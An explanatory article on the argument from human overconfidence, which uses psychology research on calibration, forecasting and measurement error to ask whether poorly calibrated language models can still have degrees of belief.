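# Human overconfidence and whether having credences requires being well calibrated

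## What is the argument from human overconfidence?

The argument from human overconfidence holds that having degrees of belief does not require a close match between confidence and accuracy. People who say they are 90% sure of their answers are usually right much less than 90% of the time, yet almost everyone accepts that people believe some things more strongly than others. The argument bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some of the training that makes them useful also makes their confidence match their accuracy less closely. If the argument is right, this mismatch alone does not show that the models lack degrees of belief.

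### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020) gives the examples of a credence of about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and one of about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. Psychologists study much the same thing under the name of subjective probability. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, describes it as "a purely internal state", meaning that there is no correct probability in the world for a single credence to match.

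Outright belief is coarser than credence, because a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Someone can believe outright both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny while being much surer of the arithmetic. A high credence also does not obviously amount to a belief. Someone with one ticket in a fair hundred-ticket lottery should have a credence of 0.99 that the ticket will lose, but many philosophers deny that the ticket holder should believe outright that it will.

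A credence also differs from a belief about a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that being 99% confident that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99% chance that it is. Suppose someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. They believe that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, but their credence that the coin will land heads is 0.5.

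Some philosophers identify credences with beliefs about another sort of probability, namely how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, objects that a person could accept bets on a proposition, and profess confidence in it, while judging that the evidence for it is weak. Perhaps nobody should be in that state, but the description makes sense, which it would not if the credence were the judgement about the evidence. Jackson mentions a different worry, that small children and animals seem to have credences without having the concept of probability. The argument from overconfidence depends little on this dispute. If credences were beliefs about probability, overconfident people would still have them, though mostly they would be false beliefs.

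### Calibration, overconfidence and calibration error

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency of truth. A person is well calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the propositions they give 80% turn out true, 60% of those they give 60% turn out true, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of credences. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that someone who gives 0.7 to a single proposition that proves false has not thereby made a mistake, but that something has gone wrong if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true.

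To measure calibration, experimenters collect many answers along with the confidence attached to each, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, and work out the proportion correct in each group. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, for instance, use ten equal intervals and an eleventh group for answers at exactly 100%. They then compute two summary figures. One is overconfidence:

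overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

A negative result means underconfidence. The other figure is calibration error, which machine-learning researchers usually call expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the proportion correct in that group and cₖ is its mean confidence. The vertical bars denote the absolute value, so a gap counts the same whether confidence is too high or too low.

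Suppose a person answers 100 questions. On 50 of them they say they are 90% sure, and they get 35 right, which is 70%. On the other 50 they say 60% and get 28 right, which is 56%. Their mean confidence is 75% and they are right on 63 questions out of 100, so their overconfidence is 12 percentage points. For the calibration error, the gap is 20 points in one group and 4 in the other, and each group holds half the answers:

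(0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 4) = 12 points

The two figures agree here only because the person is too confident in both groups. If they had got 33 of the 60% questions right instead of 28, they would have been correct on 66% of them, and so underconfident in that group. Overconfidence would then fall to 7 points, because the errors in the two groups partly cancel, while calibration error would rise to 13. Calibration error can never be smaller than overconfidence, and it can be large even when overconfidence is zero.

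Calibration concerns the long run, so a gap of 4 points on 50 questions could easily be luck, though a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be. Good calibration also does not require much knowledge. Someone who said "63%" to all 100 questions and got 63 right would have a calibration error of zero, but their confidence would be useless for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They would lack resolution, which is how much the proportion of true answers differs between those given high confidence and those given low confidence. The badly calibrated person in the example has a little resolution, since their 90% answers are right 14 percentage points more often than their 60% answers.

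### The argument

With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. People's credences are badly calibrated.
2. People have credences.
3. So good calibration is not necessary for having credences.
4. So a language model's poor calibration does not by itself show that it has no credences.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, make a similar argument about outright belief. They ascribe beliefs to language models partly because many of the stricter definitions of belief "exclude many real beliefs held by real people", which counts against those definitions.

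The claim that people's credences are badly calibrated rests on experiments in which people are "generally quite poorly calibrated", as Lichtenstein and colleagues sum them up. But the experiments measure stated confidence, so they support the claim only if the numbers people state are a fair guide to their credences. Otherwise, the fault may lie in the reporting. The questions must be fair too. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against tests loaded with deceptive items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, on which most people make the same mistake and perfect calibration is impossible. The same review found that weather forecasters do quite well, but this doesn't undermine the argument, because a few clear cases of badly calibrated credences would be enough.

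Even the premise that people have credences, which seems the least controversial, has been denied. Jackson quotes the philosopher Richard Holton as arguing that "we cannot form credences at all" and that the natural human state is plain belief. Holton still allows that people have "partial beliefs", which come in degrees, and Jackson concludes that virtually nobody denies that people have credences in a broad enough sense. The argument requires only this broad sense, provided it uses "credence" that way throughout. If a credence had to be a number precise to several decimal places, people would probably have none, and we could learn nothing from their overconfidence about what credences require.

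The argument needs the same states to be both credences and badly calibrated, so it is not enough to show that people have credences and that they also give badly calibrated numbers. An opponent could say that people have real credences about daily life, where they may be well calibrated, and merely produce numbers when a psychologist asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. This seems strained. A person who is fairly sure that absinthe is a liqueur can act on that confidence by ordering a glass, and the confidence behind the order looks like the same confidence that the psychologist asked about.

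If both premises are true, having credences does not require good calibration, because some credences lack it. How much this rules out depends on what counts as "good". Someone could instead require only some connection between confidence and truth, for example that a believer be right more often when more confident. The person in the worked example meets that requirement. Human overconfidence is therefore a counterexample only to more demanding requirements, and the comparison with people would not help show that a model has credences if its confidence bore no relation to its accuracy. This is probably the most serious limit on the argument.

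Finally, extending the argument to language models requires credence to be the same kind of thing in models as in people. According to Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, researchers who attribute credences to models mean the same kind of mental state, which plays the same role in explaining behaviour but is physically realised in a different material. If a model's "credences" were a different kind of state, they could have different requirements, and facts about people would not settle what those are.

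Even then, the argument shows only that poor calibration does not imply a lack of credences. It gives no reason to think that a model has credences. A device that printed random confidence figures next to its answers would also be badly calibrated, and it would have no credences.

### Condition, standard and evidence

Calibration can enter a discussion of credence in three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

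Calibration might be a condition on having credences, so that a system without it has none. Few people defend exactly this view, but there are similar ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), as summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), list accuracy among the conditions that an attribution of belief should satisfy, along with coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is not the same as calibration, as the example of the person who always says "63%" shows, but requiring either one makes the existence of a mental state depend on how well it tracks the truth.

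Calibration might instead be a standard that credences should meet. To say that someone ought to be better calibrated is to criticise their credences, which would make no sense if they had none. Hofweber and colleagues take a similar view of coherence, the agreement of credences with the rules of probability. For example, a rational person's credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. They regard coherence as a reasonable demand on believers, but argue that it should not be part of the account of what a credence is. On their view, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is not, because it has no beliefs. Calibration could likewise be a good standard even though most people fall short of it.

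Calibration might instead be evidence that a system has credences. If a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its accuracy, one explanation is that it internally tracks how likely its answers are to be right. But Keeling and Street cite earlier researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, and an almanac that lists how often it has rained on each date can be very well calibrated without having any credences. Models' choices can also provide evidence of credences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers models' credences from how their choices vary across decision problems, and finds it useful to describe even the less capable models as having degrees of belief.

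The argument from human overconfidence applies directly only to the claim that having credences requires being well calibrated. It doesn't affect the claim that credences should be well calibrated, since people can fail a standard that applies to them. It bears indirectly on whether calibration is evidence of having credences. If creatures that do have credences are often badly calibrated, then bad calibration is a weak sign that credences are missing. A weak sign may still count for something, so the conclusion about language models should be that bad calibration does not by itself show that they lack credences.

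### Confidence in language models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model given the words "The cat sat on the" assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "mat" and "aardvark". These are its token probabilities. During training, developers adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, which may use human ratings of the model's replies or rewards for correct answers. The result is a fine-tuned model, which is what most people use.

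Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, or they can ask the model how sure it is. The model's answer, whether a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", is called its verbal confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that verbal confidence has attracted interest partly because many companies do not let outsiders see their models' token probabilities.

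Neither of these is a credence by definition, because credences are about propositions and a token probability is about which word comes next. Hofweber and colleagues propose deriving a credence from token probabilities by asking the model whether a proposition is true, then dividing the total probability it gives to "yes" and other ways of agreeing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing together. If a model gives 0.6 to the various forms of "yes" and 0.2 to the various forms of "no", its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Keeling and Street doubt that any rule of this kind will work. It leaves out the probability on words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express degrees of confidence, and the result changes when the same question is worded differently.

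A report that a model is "badly calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure of confidence it refers to. The result also depends on which model is tested. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues) finds base models "remarkably well-calibrated" when confidence is measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree in meaning, while *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse.

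## How well calibrated are people?

People are usually more confident than they should be. On general-knowledge questions, average confidence often exceeds the proportion correct by 5 to 10 percentage points. But the gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Some people, such as weather forecasters, are very well calibrated about the things they judge every day.

### Choosing between two answers

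Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, the participant picks an answer and states a probability from 50% to 100% that it is right. The scale starts at 50% because someone who is purely guessing should be right about half the time.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used this task in experiments published in 1977, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe in their review. For two of the experiments, they chose questions that almost nobody could answer. In one, participants judged whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches. In the other, they looked at stock charts and predicted whether each stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. Participants judged 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks correctly,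 which is close to chance, and showed no sign of calibration.

In another experiment, participants had to say whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. Those who had first studied ten correctly labeled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied samples without labels, who got 51% right.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a hard-easy effect on general-knowledge questions: people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, the proportion correct ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.91, so people did notice that some tests were harder than others, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

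Part of this could come from how researchers sort the questions. They often call a question hard because many participants got it wrong. Some questions land in the hard group through bad luck, which makes people look more overconfident on hard questions than they are. To avoid this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) set each question's difficulty in advance in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*. Their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Each question compared two numbers, and the researchers counted it as easy if one was much larger than the other.

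The hard-easy effect still appeared. Participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. Of the 12 who had no training in judging probabilities, ten were underconfident on the easy questions, but the group was overconfident on the hard ones. On average, their confidence rose only 37% as much as their accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones. Sorting can't explain this, but random error in people's ratings might explain some of it.

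The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to say how overconfident people are in general, because a researcher could make the same people look overconfident by choosing harder questions or underconfident by choosing easier ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. On the test they actually took, the untrained participants were 74.1% confident on average and got 68.4% right, so they were overconfident by 5.7 points. Eleven of the 12 were overconfident, one by as much as 16.5 points.

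None of this does much harm to the argument from human overconfidence, since someone who is underconfident on easy questions is badly calibrated too.

### Giving a range

In another common task, people give a range instead of choosing an answer. An experimenter might ask a participant for two dates and want them to be 90% sure that an event happened between them. If the participant is well calibrated, 90% of such ranges will contain the right answer. Many experiments ask for a 98% range. The participant gives a low value that they think the truth has a 1% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 1% chance of exceeding. If they are well calibrated, the truth will fall outside 2% of these ranges.

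The true value falls outside people's ranges far more often than it should. The classic study is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), which had circulated as a draft since 1969. Their participants were students, mostly at Harvard Business School, who already knew the basics of decision analysis. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the first students who gave 98% ranges missed the truth 46% of the time. Other students gave ranges bounded by values they would find "astonishingly" low or high, and they still missed 38% of the time.

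Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Three new groups gave ranges for ten quantities, read a detailed report on how they had done, along with pleas to spread their extreme values further apart, and gave ranges for ten more. In two of the groups combined, misses fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, which came from a course for students from other departments, they fell from 21% to 9%. The training clearly helped, but the ranges should have missed only 2% of the time.

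Good information doesn't always help. The same review describes a 1973 experiment by Thomas Brown in which 31 people gave ranges for 14 quantities, with extensive historical data for each. For example, when they forecast the consumer price index for December 1970, they could see its value for every quarter since 1962. The true value fell outside their ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest figures in the data as their range.

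These errors are much larger than those on two-choice questions. Before training, Alpert and Raiffa's first two groups were right 61% of the time when they should have been right 98% of the time, a gap of 37 points. Some of the difference seems to come from the form of the question. When Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked students for 98% ranges in 1975, the truth fell outside them 34% of the time. Other students gave the probability that a quantity was above a given figure, for example that Canada had more than 25 million people. The ranges implied by their answers missed the truth only 5% of the time. Each group had fewer than ten students, but the difference is too large for miss rates on ranges to be a simple measure of how overconfident people are.

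### Three meanings of overconfidence

Psychologists also use "overconfidence" for errors that have little to do with calibration. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings. People may overestimate how well they have done, as when a student who got six questions right thinks he got eight. They may rank themselves too high against other people. Or they may be too sure that their beliefs are correct, which Moore and Healy call overprecision.

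A person can make one of these errors without making the others. Moore and Healy imagine people who are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20% of them scored above 5. These people think they did badly, but they are too sure of it. Difficulty also affects the errors differently. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their score but wrongly believe that they did better than others.

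Only overprecision bears directly on the calibration of credences. Someone who guesses that they got eight questions right, or that they are an above-average driver, has not given a probability that can be compared with a frequency. So the well-known finding that most people think they are better than average, even where it is correct, is not evidence for the first premise of the argument from overconfidence.

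On two-choice questions, however, overestimation and overprecision are hard to separate. Someone whose confidence averages 75% over 100 questions should expect to get 75 right. If they get 65, they were too sure of their answers, and their confidence also implied too high a score. Range questions isolate overprecision better, because a range can be too narrow whether its middle is too high or too low.

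People rarely give ranges that are too wide. Moore made this observation, and Krueger and Heck repeat it in *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore. They suggest that this is partly because researchers ask for such high levels of confidence, and they expect that ranges of which people were only 50% sure would tend to be too wide. Alpert and Raiffa's results count against this expectation, because before training, the ranges that should have contained half of the true values contained only about a third of them.

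### Forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the United States Weather Bureau collected its forecasters' probabilities of rain nationwide. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a quarter of these data, which includes more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three upcoming periods. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest.

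Forecasters can also give well-calibrated ranges. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, whose 1977 work is usually cited for forecasters' good calibration, had earlier asked some forecasters for ranges for the next day's high temperature. The temperature should have fallen outside these ranges 25% of the time, and it did so 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another.

Not all forecasters do this well. In 1951, forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were mostly too high. The review suggests that they were hedging, since people would rather carry an umbrella on a dry day than get wet without one. If so, the forecasters' credences may have been better calibrated than their forecasts. But in a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, participants predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, and the actual values fell outside their 98% ranges about 30%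 of the time. Hedging is a less likely explanation there, because the participants weren't forecasting for the public.

Bridge gives a cleaner comparison between experts and amateurs. In each hand, the bidding commits one side to winning a certain number of tricks. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players how likely that side was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated and the amateurs were overconfident. The amateurs also knew the game, so familiarity with a subject is evidently not enough for good calibration.

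Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts about world politics that 2,860 people made over three years, in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 344 questions included whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. The agency left out events that it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the questions were hard. The forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of only 2.1 points, though one would expect a lot of overconfidence on hard questions.

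Moore and colleagues compare this performance with that of Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters. The weather forecasters had a Brier score of 0.13 for the next day's rain, and the political forecasters had a score of 0.14 in the last week before each question closed. The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared gap between each probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. These similar scores aren't strong evidence of equal skill, because the Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled by their last week. The small gap between confidence and accuracy is better evidence.

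The political forecasters did worst when they were most confident. They declared themselves certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, and these came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The certain forecasts were especially inaccurate when made soon after a question opened.

### What feedback and practice explain

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are well calibrated, perhaps because they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Experiments on training partly support this explanation.

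In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions and told them after each session how well calibrated they had been. Among 12 of the participants, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. According to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. This suggests that people had mostly learned a simple correction, such as giving lower numbers, rather than a better sense of which answers they knew. The improvement also didn't always carry over to other tasks. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training.

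Correcting for overconfidence can also go too far. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their 500-question test to eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, including themselves. These experts were underconfident, with 75.0% of their answers right but an average confidence of only 68.2%. Overall they were no better calibrated than the untrained participants. They adjusted their confidence to difficulty more than the untrained participants did, but still too little. Between hard and easy questions, their confidence rose only 60% as much as their accuracy.

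Writing down reasons for and against each answer can reduce overconfidence even without feedback. Koriat and colleagues asked 73 volunteers to answer some questions in the usual way and others after listing such reasons. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. In a second experiment, people wrote down one reason for their choice, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing only a supporting reason made no difference, while writing only an opposing reason significantly improved calibration. People seem to give too little thought to how they might be wrong unless they are prompted to.

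In the political tournament, Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in an online team, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training covered probabilities, the use of past cases and the danger of overconfidence. The results are below, and figures in the last column are sometimes off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Condition | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
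|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9 | 60.7 | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5 | 61.5 | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8 | 62.9 | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3 | 63.6 | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, mainly by making them less confident, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in teams helped mainly by making people more accurate.

Practice seems to have improved calibration much less. People in their third year of the tournament were no better calibrated than those in their first, even though they had received regular scores. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that practice improved accuracy in the same series of tournaments. These findings are compatible because forecasters can get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones without becoming better calibrated.

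Moore and colleagues admit that their data do little to explain why even the people who worked alone without training were overconfident by only 4.3 points. Their forecasters were unusually well educated and keen, and many spent several hours a week on the task. They had to give a probability to every possible outcome, which may have made them consider how they could be wrong. They could also skip questions, and the average person answered only 65 of the 344, so they may have avoided subjects on which they would have done badly.

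### How large and how general the error is

Moore and colleagues cite a 2000 review by Peter Juslin and others that put average overconfidence at 9 points. This is a fair summary of laboratory experiments with two-choice questions, but because of the hard-easy effect, it partly depends on which questions researchers choose to ask. Outside the laboratory, the figures vary widely. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts found an average of 12 points, with more than 20 for long-term forecasts in the experts' own fields and about 3 for short-term forecasts outside their fields.

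Many of the early experiments used American students, but other groups are overconfident too. Lichtenstein and colleagues found very similar overconfidence among US military personnel and British undergraduates, and Moore and colleagues cite later work in which it persisted across cultures. However, one of the best results from untrained people came from 150 Israeli students, who judged the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. They had no experience with probabilities and no expertise in foreign affairs, yet they were close to perfectly calibrated, apart from a dip at 70% and some miscalibration at 0% and 100%. This single result is little evidence about Israelis in general, but it shows that even beginners can be well calibrated.

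Expertise reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In a later version of their review, whose summary Daily Speculations reprints, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that training can improve calibration only to a limited extent. More recently, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident in general and more confident in their correct answers, but their resolution was about as low as the nonexperts'.

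In most experiments people are right more often when they are more confident, so their confidence carries some information about which answers are correct, even if its resolution is low. Koriat and colleagues give typical figures: when people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 60% of the time; when they say 90%, about 75%; and when they say they are certain, about 80%. Their confidence is too high at all three levels.

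The children's sketches are an exception, and they might seem to be a counterexample even to the weaker requirement that a believer be right more often when more confident. Someone could be fairly sure that an Asian child drew a particular sketch, and be ready to act on that belief, even though they were no more likely to be right about such sketches when they were more confident. It would be odd to say that they had no credence about the sketch. But a defender of the weaker requirement could reply that it applies to a person's credences as a whole, and that the same person is right more often when more confident on many other subjects.

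## Is the error in people's credences or in how they are reported and measured?

The error is partly in people's credences and partly in how they are reported and measured. On two-choice questions, much of the measured overconfidence comes from researchers' choice of questions and from random error in people's answers. But some overconfidence remains after accounting for these, and people have agreed to stake money on answers they were much too sure of, which is hard to explain if the error is only in the reporting.

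The difference matters because the argument from human overconfidence needs the credences themselves to be badly calibrated.

### Misleading questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that people's confidence is better calibrated to their everyday environment than to quiz questions. For example, people who are asked whether Solingen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants, and who don't remember the figures, look for a clue, such as whether only one of the two cities has a football team in the top German league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with a team was larger in 91% of the pairs where this clue applied. Someone who had learned this pattern from experience would choose the city with the team and be about 91% sure, so they would be well calibrated over all such pairs.

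Quiz writers, however, don't choose pairs at random. They like surprising answers, so they might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but not whether Berlin or Rome is. If a test has unusually many questions on which good clues mislead, people are right less often but just as confident, so they look overconfident.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. They drew 25 cities at random and used every possible pair, so they could not favour tricky pairs. They then repeated the experiment with 97 new students and a new sample of cities.

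| Questions | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 66.7 | 52.9 | 13.8 |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8 | 71.7 | −0.9 |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 71.6 | 56.2 | 15.4 |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1 | 75.3 | 2.8 |

Peter Juslin reported a similar result in 1994. People were overconfident on questions that others had picked as suitable for a quiz, but not on questions drawn at random.

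Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They asked people to compare American states and found overconfidence on topics where participants got only about half the answers right, such as which of two states had the higher voting rate.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) answered this objection by reviewing 130 sets of results from two-choice general-knowledge tests. The average overconfidence of 9 points given earlier comes from this review, but it covers only the 95 sets for which there was no evidence that researchers had drawn the questions at random. In the other 35 sets, overconfidence averaged 1 point. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% of the random questions right and 64% of the others.

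The reviewers then looked only at hard tests, on which people got less than 70% right, and matched the two groups for difficulty. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. So selection matters even when difficulty is equal, but it accounts for only about half of the overconfidence on hard tests.

This explanation does less damage to the argument from human overconfidence than it seems to. A person who is sure that New York is farther north than Rome really is sure of it, even if the question is unfair. The explanation shows why a sensible person would have that credence, but not that the credence is accurate or that the person never had it.

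Someone could make good calibration a condition on having credences, but require it only on the kinds of question that a person has learned from, in the proportions in which they normally come up. Poor calibration on trick questions would then not be a counterexample. The average results for random city pairs fit this requirement well, but the details fit it less well. In the first experiment, only 90.8% of the answers that students called certain were correct, and students were underconfident when they reported low confidence. These errors cancelled out in the measure of overconfidence, which was near zero, but not in the measure of calibration error. The averages also combine many people, whereas the requirement applies to each person's credences. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the city pairs and 37 were underconfident, though chance explains some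 of that spread.

### Random error

The errors at the two ends of the scale may have a duller explanation. Suppose that a person's credences are perfectly calibrated but that they are a little careless in turning them into numbers. They answer 1,600 questions, with a credence of 0.6 in 400 of their answers, 0.7 in another 400, 0.8 in another 400 and 0.9 in the rest. Half the time they state their credence correctly. A quarter of the time they say a number 10 points too low, and a quarter of the time a number 10 points too high. An experimenter who groups the answers by stated confidence would find this:

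| Stated confidence (%) | Number of answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 60 | 300 | 63.3 |
| 70 | 400 | 70.0 |
| 80 | 400 | 80.0 |
| 90 | 300 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 90.0 |

The person seems overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. In all 100 of their "certain" answers, they had a credence of 0.9 and happened to say a number that was too high. Overall they are neither overconfident nor underconfident, because their mean confidence and their proportion correct are both 75%. They still have a calibration error of 2.5 points, none of which comes from their credences.

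As with any noisy measurement, the highest confidence reports are partly high by chance, so what they measure tends to be less extreme. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show either error. When researchers group answers by stated confidence and check how many were right, people tend to look overconfident. When researchers group events by objective probability and look at the confidence people gave, people tend to look underconfident, because their numbers are less extreme than the probabilities.

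Random error in how people report their confidence can also produce a hard-easy effect. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only misstate their confidence upwards, and someone who is certain can only misstate it downwards. Random error will therefore make people look overconfident on a test full of guesses and underconfident on a test full of certainties. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model with this kind of error to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. It matched the calibration curve closely, with a typical error in the reports of about 14 points.

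Juslin and colleagues estimated that this effect alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people got half the questions right, and 6 points of underconfidence where they got everything right. Bad luck can also make a test look harder and people look more overconfident. To correct for this, they used a method from Joshua Klayman and others, which judges difficulty from one half of the questions and overconfidence from the other half. With both corrections, the expected overconfidence on a test with half the answers right fell to 3 points. Juslin and colleagues advise caution about this figure because each correction rests on its own assumptions.

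A good fit doesn't show where the random error arises. It could arise when people put a number on a steady credence, in which case the credence may be accurate. But the credence itself could vary from moment to moment, depending on what the person happens to remember. Some credences would then really be too high when stated, and the calibration curve would look the same.

### Answers built from samples

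In two more recent models, the randomness comes from memory. The models were designed mainly to explain why people's probability judgements break the rules of probability, but they are also relevant to calibration.

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people judge how likely something is by recalling relevant cases and counting how many fit. Each time they check a case, there is a small chance, d, that they misread it. If the true proportion in memory is p, their average estimate is:

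average estimate = (1 − 2d) × p + d

If 90% of cases fit and each case has a 10% chance of being misread, the average estimate is 0.82. Misreading pulls estimates towards 0.5 because, when most cases fit, people will on average miscount more cases that fit than cases that don't.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose instead that people read their memories correctly but draw only a few samples, and then allow for how few there are. If S of N samples favour a proposition, the estimate is:

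estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

Here β sets how strongly people correct towards 0.5. Suppose a person's memory supports each of many propositions to degree 0.8, 80% of these propositions are true, and the person draws five samples for each. All five will favour the proposition about 33% of the time. In those cases, without any correction, the person would say "100%" and be right only 80% of the time. If β is 1, they would say 6/7, or about 86%, and be too confident by only 6 points.

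Small samples could also help explain why people give ranges that are too narrow, since a handful of remembered values will rarely include the most extreme ones.

On either model, the person's credence could be the 0.8 that their whole memory supports, which is well calibrated, or the estimate they have just made from five samples. What they do next seems relevant. If they draw new samples each time they act, their choices will on average reflect 0.8, and the "100%" was a passing error. If they keep acting on the first estimate, there is a good case that they have become too confident.

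### Two answers from the same person

Gigerenzer and colleagues found another reason to doubt that stated confidence is always a good guide to credence. After every 50 questions, they asked the students to estimate how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions in the first experiment, the students' stated confidence implied about 33 correct out of 50, but their estimates averaged about 25. The true figure was about 26.

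Either the students' credences didn't fit together, or their stated confidence was higher than their credences. The accuracy of some of their score guesses doesn't clearly favour the second explanation, because on the city questions they guessed about 27 out of 50 when they had got about 36 right. Their guesses also barely changed between an easy test and a hard one, so they may have been estimating how well they usually do on quizzes, as Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest.

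The students also used "100%" loosely. In the first experiment, they estimated that 93% of the answers they had called 100% certain were correct, when 88.8% were. Asked about this after the second experiment, most students explained that they had been fully confident in each answer but knew that a few would be wrong, without knowing which. By the rules of probability, someone with a credence of 1 in each of ten answers must also have a credence of 1 that all ten are right. So by "100%" the students more plausibly meant something like "as sure as I ever am about this sort of thing". If so, part of the overconfidence at the top of the scale comes from rounding up.

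### What remains after correction

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used methods designed to separate real bias from the statistical effects of random error. They still found some overconfidence overall, but the amount depended greatly on the form of the question, with little on two-choice questions and a lot when people gave ranges. It also varied by topic and by person. After they corrected for the statistical problem with difficulty, hard questions no longer produced significantly more overconfidence than easy ones.

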